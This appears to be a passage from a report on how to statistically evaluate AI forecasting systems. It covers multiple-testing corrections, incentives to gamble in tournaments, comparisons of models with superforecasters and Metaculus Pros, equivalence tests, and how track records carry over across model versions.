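The simplest standard correction for multiple tests, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* applied it to eight main tests, and none of its three tests on the size of models' forecasting errors remained significant. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping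 at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant, which suits a search for promising entries.

The correction must cover every test the researcher ran, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects across all pairs of models by default. 173 bots form 14,878 pairs, and uncorrected tests would produce about 740 significant differences even if all the bots were equally good. The 527 tests of ForecastBench entries against the market price needed a correction for the same reason.

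Correcting for multiple tests makes real differences harder to detect, so running fewer tests is often better. Metaculus makes one main comparison each season, between a team of bots and the team of Pros. Choosing the bots by their performance on a separate set of questions prevents luck in that selection from biasing the comparison, except where the two sets are related.

Even a good entry will usually do worse after it has come first. Paleka and colleagues call this the winner's curse. The top entry probably had both skill and luck, and only the skill is likely to last. Its score on new questions is a better estimate of its ability than the score that put it first.

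### Betting everything on a shared cause

A forecaster who wants to win a tournament has a reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with 10 yes/no questions and 35 forecasters. Five skilled forecasters changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random on the question they considered closest to 50%. This group reached the top five more often than any other. Ten equally skilled forecasters who reported their honest probabilities reached it least often, behind even the unskilled group.

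In a second simulation, participants forecast a distribution over a number for each question, and one participant knew the correct distributions. In a five-question tournament, this participant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers, 16.2% after distorting one answer, and 17.3% with the best strategy that distorted two. Sempere and Lawsen picked the best results from many simulated strategies, so these gains are probably a little too high, for the same reason that a leaderboard winner's score is. The incentive to distort a single answer was much smaller in tournaments with more than about ten questions.

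The outcomes in these simulations were independent, so each gamble affected only one question. When outcomes share a cause, a forecaster can gamble on many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in September 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. Many of the outcomes depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A gambler assumes one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly.

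Their mathematical example replaces the election with a hidden coin toss. Each event in the set has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. The table gives the expected logarithmic score per question, where higher is better.

| Forecast for every event | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (bets on heads) | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
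| 33% (bets on tails) | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 50% (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but will almost never come first if both gamblers take part and there are many questions. With 100 questions, a gambler who guessed the coin correctly beats the honest forecaster about 96% of the time, and adding more questions that depend on the same coin raises that probability. A larger question set makes it harder to win by gambling on single questions, but not by betting on a cause that the questions share.

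This can happen without anyone gambling deliberately. If developers enter many models with different political or economic leanings, some will favor the outcomes that occur, and those models will rank highest together. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind, because their answers often contradict each other. Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem when one event affects almost every question, as the COVID-19 pandemic would have done in 2020, because those questions then belong to one cluster.

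The best remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. In the coin example, suppose each period has many questions and its own coin toss. After one period, the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. After two, the gambler has the better total only if both guesses were right, a one in four chance. After three, the chance is one in eight. Paleka and colleagues add that the due dates for forecasts have to change too. If a model made all its forecasts in September 2024, questions that resolve in spring 2025 and in autumn 2025 would all depend on the same election.

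Organizers can also weaken the incentive to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that participants benefit from raising their expected score and not only from finishing near the top. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, participants have little reason to work carefully, and if it rises too steeply, they have a reason to gamble again.

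Success over separate periods is not enough to show skill if the number of entries is unlimited. Eight gamblers could cover all eight possible results of three coin tosses, and one of them would call every toss correctly. A researcher testing whether a particular system is good should therefore name the system, the scoring rule and the method of analysis before the forecasts are due. If the researcher instead picks the system from a leaderboard, its test should begin with the next period's questions.

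## Comparing models with human forecasters

To separate skill from luck, psychologists who scored human forecasters picked the best forecasters of one year and scored them again the next. That research identified the superforecasters with whom developers now compare their language models.

### How human track records began

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They made roughly 28,000 probability forecasts over nearly two decades from the mid-1980s. A typical question was whether a quantity such as economic growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock measured calibration and discrimination separately and found few signs that expertise improved either. Experts did about as well outside their own field as inside it, and simple rules that extended recent trends did better than most experts.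 Many experts also later remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, which is a good reason to record forecasts before the outcome is known.

The next large test was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

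According to *Superforecasting* (2015) by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project named the best 58 of its about 2,800 volunteers superforecasters at the end of the first year. It selected roughly the top 2% again in later years and put the superforecasters into small elite teams.

About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the first year's scores had been pure luck, only about one of the 58 would have reached the top 2% again. Forecasters' scores in successive years had a correlation of about 0.65. If skill stays the same and luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, skill accounts for about 65% of the variance in a year's scores. A forecaster who scores two standard deviations above average one year would then be expected to score about 1.3 standard deviations above average the next.

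If scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.65 alone would keep only about a quarter of the top 2% in that group. Working in elite teams probably explains much of why more of them stayed. The project also randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to work in teams or alone, and the teams were 23% more accurate on average. The persistence is strong evidence of skill, but it partly reflects the help that superforecasters gave each other. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that superforecasters were better than other participants at both calibration and discrimination.

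Later results are more mixed. Superforecasters led ForecastBench's first human comparison in 2024, ahead of the general public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference between superforecasters and subject experts. That comparison used 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament about risks to humanity, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

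Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a more recent example. On the day before the US elections in November 2026, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 Senate races had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket. (These figures assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. Otherwise the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.)

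Four races, in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, account for 0.012 of the 0.015 difference. In each, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher probability than the market did, and the Democrat won. The superforecasters may have judged each state better, or they may have leaned toward the party that did well nationally. Sixteen races on one night aren't enough to show which.

### What changes when the forecaster is a model

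A model can answer every question in a tournament, which can raise its rank without making its forecasts better. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, a Metaculus bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 participants, in the top 3%, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But only 54 participants had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, in the lower half.

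The same caution applies to a more impressive result from the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. People in an open tournament choose which questions to answer and how much time to spend on them. A fair comparison uses only questions that both sides answered.

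Updating also affects the score. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers could change a forecast until the question closed, and the project averaged the Brier scores from each day. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the next 50, and the event happens. The average score is 0.085, while scoring only the first forecast would give 0.16. ForecastBench scores one set of answers per round, so it does not measure how well forecasters respond to later news. People find daily updates tedious, but a model can produce them easily, so a test that included them might favor models. However, Good Judgment regards updating as a strength of its superforecasters.

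Human forecasters get tired and have less time for research than models do. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters in ForecastBench had to answer many questions in very little time. A model can put the same effort into its two-hundredth answer as into its first. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a person's week of research in half an hour. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic in the Ethiopian election board's documents. De Neufville used to think that models' weaker judgment would keep them well behind people, but now thinks that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long.

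Human forecasters can learn from their mistakes over several seasons, so a person's record may combine a weak first year with a strong third. A frozen model's ability stays the same throughout the test unless its scaffold supplies earlier forecasts and outcomes.

Incentives also differ. A person may exaggerate to win a prize or hedge to protect a reputation. With a model, it is the developer who stands to gain, and who can enter several versions and advertise the best. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expects that one of the many AI entries will eventually beat the human score by chance.

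Whether the human score comes from one person or a group also matters. When Bastani and colleagues compared GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters' median forecast, a reader objected that a group's median usually beats most of its members. The objection is fair, and a comparison with the typical individual superforecaster would have been easier for the model. The objection applies less to the newest systems, because many of them pool several models or runs. The median forecast of people who work separately also differs from a team's forecast, because they cannot correct one another's mistakes.

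*AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. Professional forecasters use such tools too, so a comparison of humans with AI may actually compare people using AI with AI alone.

### ForecastBench's parity claim

ForecastBench's human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, as Dominus describes. Good Judgment estimates that each question got about eight answers on average. By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions in that round had resolved, along with 521 dataset questions. The two types have equal weight overall, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question. Good Judgment also says that the questions resolved so far lean toward short time horizons.

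The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed within about a year. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues noted that the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place, from second a year earlier. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that by January 2026, systems from xAI and Cassi shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system passed them on market questions at the end of June.

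In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had "likely reached parity" on the benchmark. The superforecasters still ranked first overall, but several systems were no longer significantly worse. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would be at least this far behind by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These three results are weaker evidence of parity. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a deficit of about 1.1 standard errors, so the data are compatible with anything from a small lead to a deficit of about three standard errors.

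Cassi's lead on market questions is also very uncertain. By Dominus's figures, its advantage over the market price was 0.0047 larger than the superforecasters', but the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for this difference. Cassi's true lead could be as large as 0.029, or the superforecasters could be ahead by as much as 0.020.

The institute warns about the age of the human forecasts and notes that results may change as more questions resolve. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better, and points out that forecasts could be more accurate than the superforecasters' median.

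A new round with human forecasters would remove the largest source of doubt, because people and current systems could answer the same questions. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

Earlier claims of parity were weaker because they relied on backtests. For example, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept this or similar results as conclusive, because of possible leaks. The AIA Forecaster's live test covered only 64 markets and compared the system with market prices, not with superforecasters.

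### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial stake in the result, but its arguments are still worth answering. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, makes four main points.

- The human scores are a snapshot from 2024, while AI systems keep improving.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In its own projects, the company normally has at least 16 people per question, who discuss their forecasts and revise them.
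- Some market questions resemble dataset questions. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is a matter for climate data more than political judgment.
- AI systems may be copying market prices, and the July announcement did not discuss this.

The project's own experiments support the complaint about teams, so ForecastBench compares AI with a cheaper form of superforecasting than the one Good Judgment sells. The snapshot's age is a problem for the statistics, but it does not show that the superforecasters would do better today. In April, Good Judgment also objected that developers now know the dataset templates, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024.

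The superforecasters saw the market prices too, which weakens the objection about copying. Dominus found that some of their explanations referred to the price, including one that called a price of 36% "about right". Cassi also uses the price openly. If its forecast is far from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. In an earlier version, this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. A system that only copied the price could not have beaten the market, though Cassi's lead may be partly luck.

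Some of Good Judgment's evidence soon went out of date. In April, the company dismissed a brief AI lead on dataset questions as noise, because three of four Google DeepMind models had fallen back below the superforecasters within weeks. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's July reply also cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros led "by a large margin". In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a much closer result.

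Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices, while Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast briefly fell below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. The Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the test is too small to show much about forecasting in general.

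The types of question that ForecastBench leaves out may matter more. Alexander wrote in July that AI superforecasters had arrived, but he expects AI to still be behind on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The institute tested such questions about a year earlier, and models did much worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought top superforecasters were still better.

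Equal scores can also hide a weakness that people and models share. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, that year, and AI then solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence of bias, but repeated errors in the same direction do suggest it.

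### FutureEval's contest with professionals

FutureEval needs no adjustment for the age of the human forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the human Pros had three days for each question, saw one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. Bots had only the last hour and a half before the question closed, but could start with the latest news. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

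The table gives the bot team's head-to-head scores against the Pros. A negative score means that the Pros were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6 |

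The last interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

For the first four seasons, the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the Pros. The jump between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance. The further change to −0.26 could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

In spring, the bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes/no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures, since there were only nine multiple-choice questions. One rule also made numeric questions harder for people, who have to shape their distributions by clicking on a screen, while bots can submit any distribution through software. Some developers used this to put all the probability on whole numbers when no other answer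 was possible. Metaculus converted such questions to a different format when it discovered the practice.

Individual Pros did better against the bots than the team result suggests. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The Pros could read each other's forecasts and comments, so each Pro's score already included some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots worked separately, so pooling could improve their results more.

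The Pros also had the better score on 64% of the spring questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen less than 1% of the time. But the bots' wins were often larger, so this does not show that the Pros were more accurate. Suppose several events each have an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster gives them 80% while another gives them 85%. The second forecaster scores better on the 80% of events that happen, but so much worse on the rest that its average score is 0.9 points lower. The Pros may have been slightly more confident than the bots in this way, or the bots may have found important information on a few questions.

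### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two forecasters were equally accurate. Small or noisy samples rarely produce a significant difference, so a high p-value can result from equal ability or from too little data. Metaculus says that the lack of a significant difference in its spring result is not the same as a tie.

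To show that two forecasters are about equally good, we need an equivalence test. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the true difference.
3. Conclude that the forecasters are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the bots are worse by more than the margin and the other to rule out that they are better by more than the margin.

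If Metaculus had chosen a margin of five points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 57% and 60%, the teams would count as equivalent in spring, when the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. They would narrowly miss in summer, when it runs from about −5.6 to 5.0. The summer result is weaker evidence of equality, despite its smaller gap and much higher p-value, because it is less precise. With a margin of three points, the teams would not count as equivalent in either season.

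How large a difference matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to replace professionals with cheaper bots needs to know only that the bots are not much worse, and the spring data rule out a deficit of more than about 4.3 points at the 5% level. A user who considered even two points important would need far more questions. If the teams were truly equal and scores varied as much as in spring, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within two points would require about 700 shared questions.

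The results on ForecastBench's market questions fail a similar test for parity. A reasonable margin is 0.01 in the Brier score, FutureSearch's threshold for a substantial difference. The 90% interval for Cassi's lead over the superforecasters runs from about −0.016 to 0.025, which extends beyond that margin in both directions. Good evidence of parity would need a narrower interval, which the planned human round could provide.

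### Tuned systems, plain models and projected dates

Systems with carefully built scaffolds come closest to human performance. Plain models with simple prompts are still behind, but estimates of the gap vary. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots using GPT-5 scored 5 to 11 points per question more than Metaculus's plain GPT-5 bot. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to about nine months of progress. In November 2026, Alexander put the lag at about six months and expected plain models to match top humans by the end of the year.

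Scaffolds have become more important in Metaculus's tournaments. Metaculus's best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The spring result exaggerates the effect of scaffolds, because that bot used GPT-5.1 while most of the leading developers surveyed used GPT-5.4.

A simple scaffold can do as well as a complicated one. The xAI system that shared second place on ForecastBench in January gave the model ordinary search and programming tools, ran it eight times and averaged the answers. Cassi reached the same score with a system that wrote sub-questions, filtered news by relevance and date, and had one model review the forecasts of others. Reasoning effort can matter as much as a scaffold. With the same prompt, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at a high reasoning setting and 4.6 at the standard one. Metaculus compared the two settings for eight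 models, and all eight scored better at the higher setting, though the comparisons all used the same questions.

Projections of when AI would match top humans depend on which AI they track. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus projected that plain bots would reach parity in June 2027. They were about 16 points behind the Pros, or roughly 18 months of progress at 0.9 points a month.

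Kučinskas and colleagues note that the projected date for models to match superforecasters moved slightly when ForecastBench switched from the Brier score to the Brier Index. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released 23 months later, had a score of 0.101. A straight line through these scores reaches the superforecasters' 0.081 after another 15 months. On the index, the same three scores are 63.8, 68.2 and 71.5, and a straight line takes another 17 months. Progress can't be linear on both scales, and Kučinskas and colleagues have no strong evidence that it is linear on either. The published intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the chance that progress speeds up or slows down.

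In January 2026, the institute projected parity in June for dataset questions and in August for market questions, but not until November for the overall score. The overall date is probably later because different systems led on each question type, and overall parity requires one system that is good at both.

The July announcement came about four months before the projected date, but it said only that the difference between the best AI score and the superforecasters' score was not significant. The projections were for when the two scores would be equal, which is a harder target. Respondents to a survey published in February 2026 had expected a longer wait. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

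### What the total scores leave out

Tetlock's early study reported calibration and discrimination separately, but the two main comparisons between AI and people report only total scores. Two forecasters can get the same total score even if one is better calibrated and the other is better at discrimination.

Suppose a model and a group of people answer the same questions, with an uncertainty term of 0.22.

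| Forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution term | Brier score | Score with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| People | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The total scores are equal, but the model separates likely events from unlikely ones better. A good recalibration curve would put it ahead.

Recalibrating only one side's forecasts can change which side scores better. This happened in an earlier backtest, whose claim of parity between a language model and the human crowd is disputed. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952. Recalibrating the model's forecasts with Platt scaling improved its score to 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the researchers did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. The result also did not hold up in an informal check on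 other questions.

Models and human forecasters each have some separate evidence on calibration. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it does not recalibrate its forecasts because it finds current models already broadly well calibrated. This is a developer's account of its own system, and Metaculus's bots gained noticeably from recalibration in early 2025. For humans, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This evidence concerns crowds and markets, whose calibration may differ from that of superforecasters or Pros.

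The most relevant evidence on discrimination is Vaticinus Research's finding that superforecasters added much more information to market prices than leading models did. The human sample was small and most of the models were plain ones, so this does not settle how the best current systems compare with human forecasters.

Anyone with the individual forecasts could calculate Murphy's terms for both sides, but the human samples are too small to estimate them precisely. If superforecasters used only the probabilities 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on the 57 resolved market questions and were perfectly calibrated, their reliability term would still average about 0.015 by chance, almost as large as their lead of 0.017 over the market price. With 500 unrelated questions, that average would fall to about 0.002.

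## Carrying a track record over to a new model version

A person who forecasts for several years builds up a single record, but a developer may replace a language model before many of the questions it forecast have resolved. Anyone who wants to use the replacement then has to decide how much of the old model's record applies to it.

### Whose record it is

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a text. A track record is easiest to interpret when it covers a single set of weights and everything else, such as the reasoning setting, also stays the same. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence. With the same weights, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting, 0.121 at the high setting and 0.141 at the low one.

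A track record can also belong to a product name such as ChatGPT, which stays the same when the developer replaces the underlying model. Most users know only the name, so they would look up this record, but it may be a poor guide to how well the current model forecasts.

A forecasting company's customers use a whole system. Cassi's system had the same general design in July 2026 as in January, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the company had refined how it gathers and organizes information and made better use of data sources. The January scores are good evidence about the July system only if these changes had little effect on its forecasts. Dates in entry names help distinguish versions. For example, the Cassi entry that Dominus tested against market prices is called Cassi-2026-05-10.

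A researcher measuring AI progress needs a separate record for each set of weights, while a buyer of forecasts needs a record for the system that will produce them. Metaculus names its own bots after both the model and the search provider, as in "metac-gpt-4o+asknews", so changing either creates a new forecaster with an empty record.

### Four changes and their effects

A developer first trains a base model to predict text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, using people's ratings or answers that software can check. Both stages change the weights but can affect forecasts differently.

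| What changes | Possible effect on calibration | Possible effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Better or worse, and the old version's errors are a poor guide | Usually better over several upgrades, though one upgrade may add too little to measure |
| New post-training on the same base | Large, in a direction that depends on what the training rewards | Often smaller |
| New prompt or tools | A prompt can push all probabilities up, down or toward 50% | Better search adds information, and worse search removes it |
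| Nothing, but the questions are later | Base rates learned in training go out of date | Worse as the model misses more recent events, unless search makes up for it |

The two effects can cancel out in the Brier score, so an upgrade that leaves the score unchanged may still help a user who recalibrates the forecasts.

### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's expected calibration error was 0.007, close to perfect, but it rose to 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI took the confidence from the model's token probabilities for the answer letters, so the result doesn't cover forecasts or probabilities stated in text.

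One likely cause is a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. A model that is 70% sure of an answer gets the same reward for giving it as a model that is 99% sure, so the training does nothing to discourage overconfidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite evidence that reinforcement learning with such rewards makes calibration worse. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) also cites two studies in which calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. Other rewards can improve it, as Igoe and colleagues showed when they trained Qwen3 on a strictly proper score.

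Users therefore can't tell from the word "post-training" whether calibration has improved or worsened. Hu and colleagues want benchmark reports to include calibration measurements as standard. If a developer doesn't publish them, users have to measure each new version's calibration themselves.

### Comparisons of successive versions

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same task of telling prime numbers from composite ones. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, barely better than chance, partly because the June version less often followed the instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at the task over the same period. The study did not test forecasting, but it showed that versions of a model with the same product name can perform very differently.

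The most direct test of how upgrades affect forecasting is *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* by Li, Li and Cong (2026). They gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from prediction markets, without access to news or search. On questions from after the training cut-offs, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Within the Claude family, neither newer nor larger models were significantly better. Each model's score varied more across topics than the Claude models' scores varied from each other, so a change in the mix of questions could easily be mistaken for the effect of an upgrade.

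Upgrades may still improve forecasts despite this result. The models had no search, so the test could not detect any improvement in how well they find and use news. The differences may also have been too small to detect. Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the best models' Brier scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, an upgrade after four months would improve the score by about 0.005. If the difference between two versions' scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.06, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.005 improvement requires about 1,130 independent shared questions.

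Live results show the same difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1, and Metaculus ran both in its spring 2026 tournament with the same prompt and news search. The table gives their average scores per question against Metaculus's other bots, with 95% intervals.

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.3 (7.2 to 15.5) | 8.6 (5.1 to 12.1) |
| Standard | 4.6 (1.3 to 7.8) | 6.5 (3.7 to 9.3) |

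GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.2 at the high setting and worse at the standard setting. Both gaps are about one standard error or less, if we treat the scores as independent, so we can't tell from this tournament which version forecasts better. The results do show that someone who upgraded from GPT-5.1 at the high setting to GPT-5.2 at the standard setting would probably have lost accuracy.

A newer model version does not always give better confidence estimates. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of all 15 models, 0.367, much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. It is a small model, though, and the large model of the same generation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied for the best score at 0.103. The Gemini 2.5 models also declined many questions about the exact wording of books, often on copyright grounds, while the Gemini 3 models declined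 almost none. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so part of a change in score between versions can come from questions that only one version answered.

*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found no steady improvement across three successive releases of Meta's Llama. The newest release matched the direction of the human survey result in 10 of 14 cases, while the two older ones each matched it in 13. A difference of three cases could easily be chance, and imitating survey answers is a different skill from forecasting.

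### The same model with different tools

Metaculus also tested the scaffold in its spring 2026 tournament by running eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 with the same prompt but different search setups. The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points per question (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99), and the bot with AskNews 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). AskNews did better than eight other setups, including one with no research.

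Metaculus's results suggest that some search setups are worse than others, although it concludes that no search provider is clearly better and that any differences could be noise. That conclusion is fair for the top two, but the interval for AskNews does not overlap those for Exa Online, Exa Answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro Grounding. If two 95% intervals are about equally wide and do not overlap, the difference between the scores is at least 2.8 times its standard error, assuming independent errors. Eleven equally good bots form 55 pairs, which would produce about 0.3 such gaps on average, and here there were at least three. These gaps are not independent evidence, because they all involve the same AskNews bot. The three setups averaged at least 3.5 points less than AskNews, which is about four months of model progress at the rate of 0.9 points a month.

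The World Cup forecasts also show that tools can matter as much as the model. Web search improved the score by 0.023 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040), while none of the 21 pairs of models that Schröder and colleagues compared differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The best and worst models were still 0.040 apart, so search did not necessarily matter more than the choice of model. The effect of search was easier to detect partly because the researchers could average it over all seven models.

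Changing only the prompt can also lower a score. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to those of Metaculus's human community. The tuned prompt brought them closer than the original did, but it averaged 2.76 points per question in the autumn 2025 tournament, while the original averaged 4.71.

Prompts and tools can also work differently with a new model. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a prompt that makes models state better-calibrated confidence when they check texts for factual accuracy. The prompt made many older models' yes/no verdicts less accurate but barely reduced the accuracy of models from after mid-2025. If a developer rejected such a prompt for an old version, it is therefore worth trying again with the new one. In the World Cup test, some models with web search used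 it for every forecast, while one used it for only 48%. Replacing one of these models with another could therefore make a system do much less research, even if the search tool stayed the same.

### When the same weights grow old

A model's forecasts can get worse even if the model stays the same, because the world changes after its training. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested eight older models on questions that other language models had written from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions.

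These figures overstate how quickly forecasts age. For most models with a known training cut-off, much of the test period came before the cut-off, so the early questions tested memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on true/false questions fell at an annual rate of 4.8% before its April 2024 cut-off and 12.4% after it. But the data ended in December 2024, so each month after the cut-off could be compared only with a month of 2023, which the model might remember. Most of the steeper fall may therefore come from the switch from remembering to forecasting. GPT-4's accuracy on true/false questions fell more slowly after its cut-off, at 2.0% a year compared with 5.8% before it. The researchers also counted refusals as wrong answers. Paleka and colleagues criticized this question set because most of its questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

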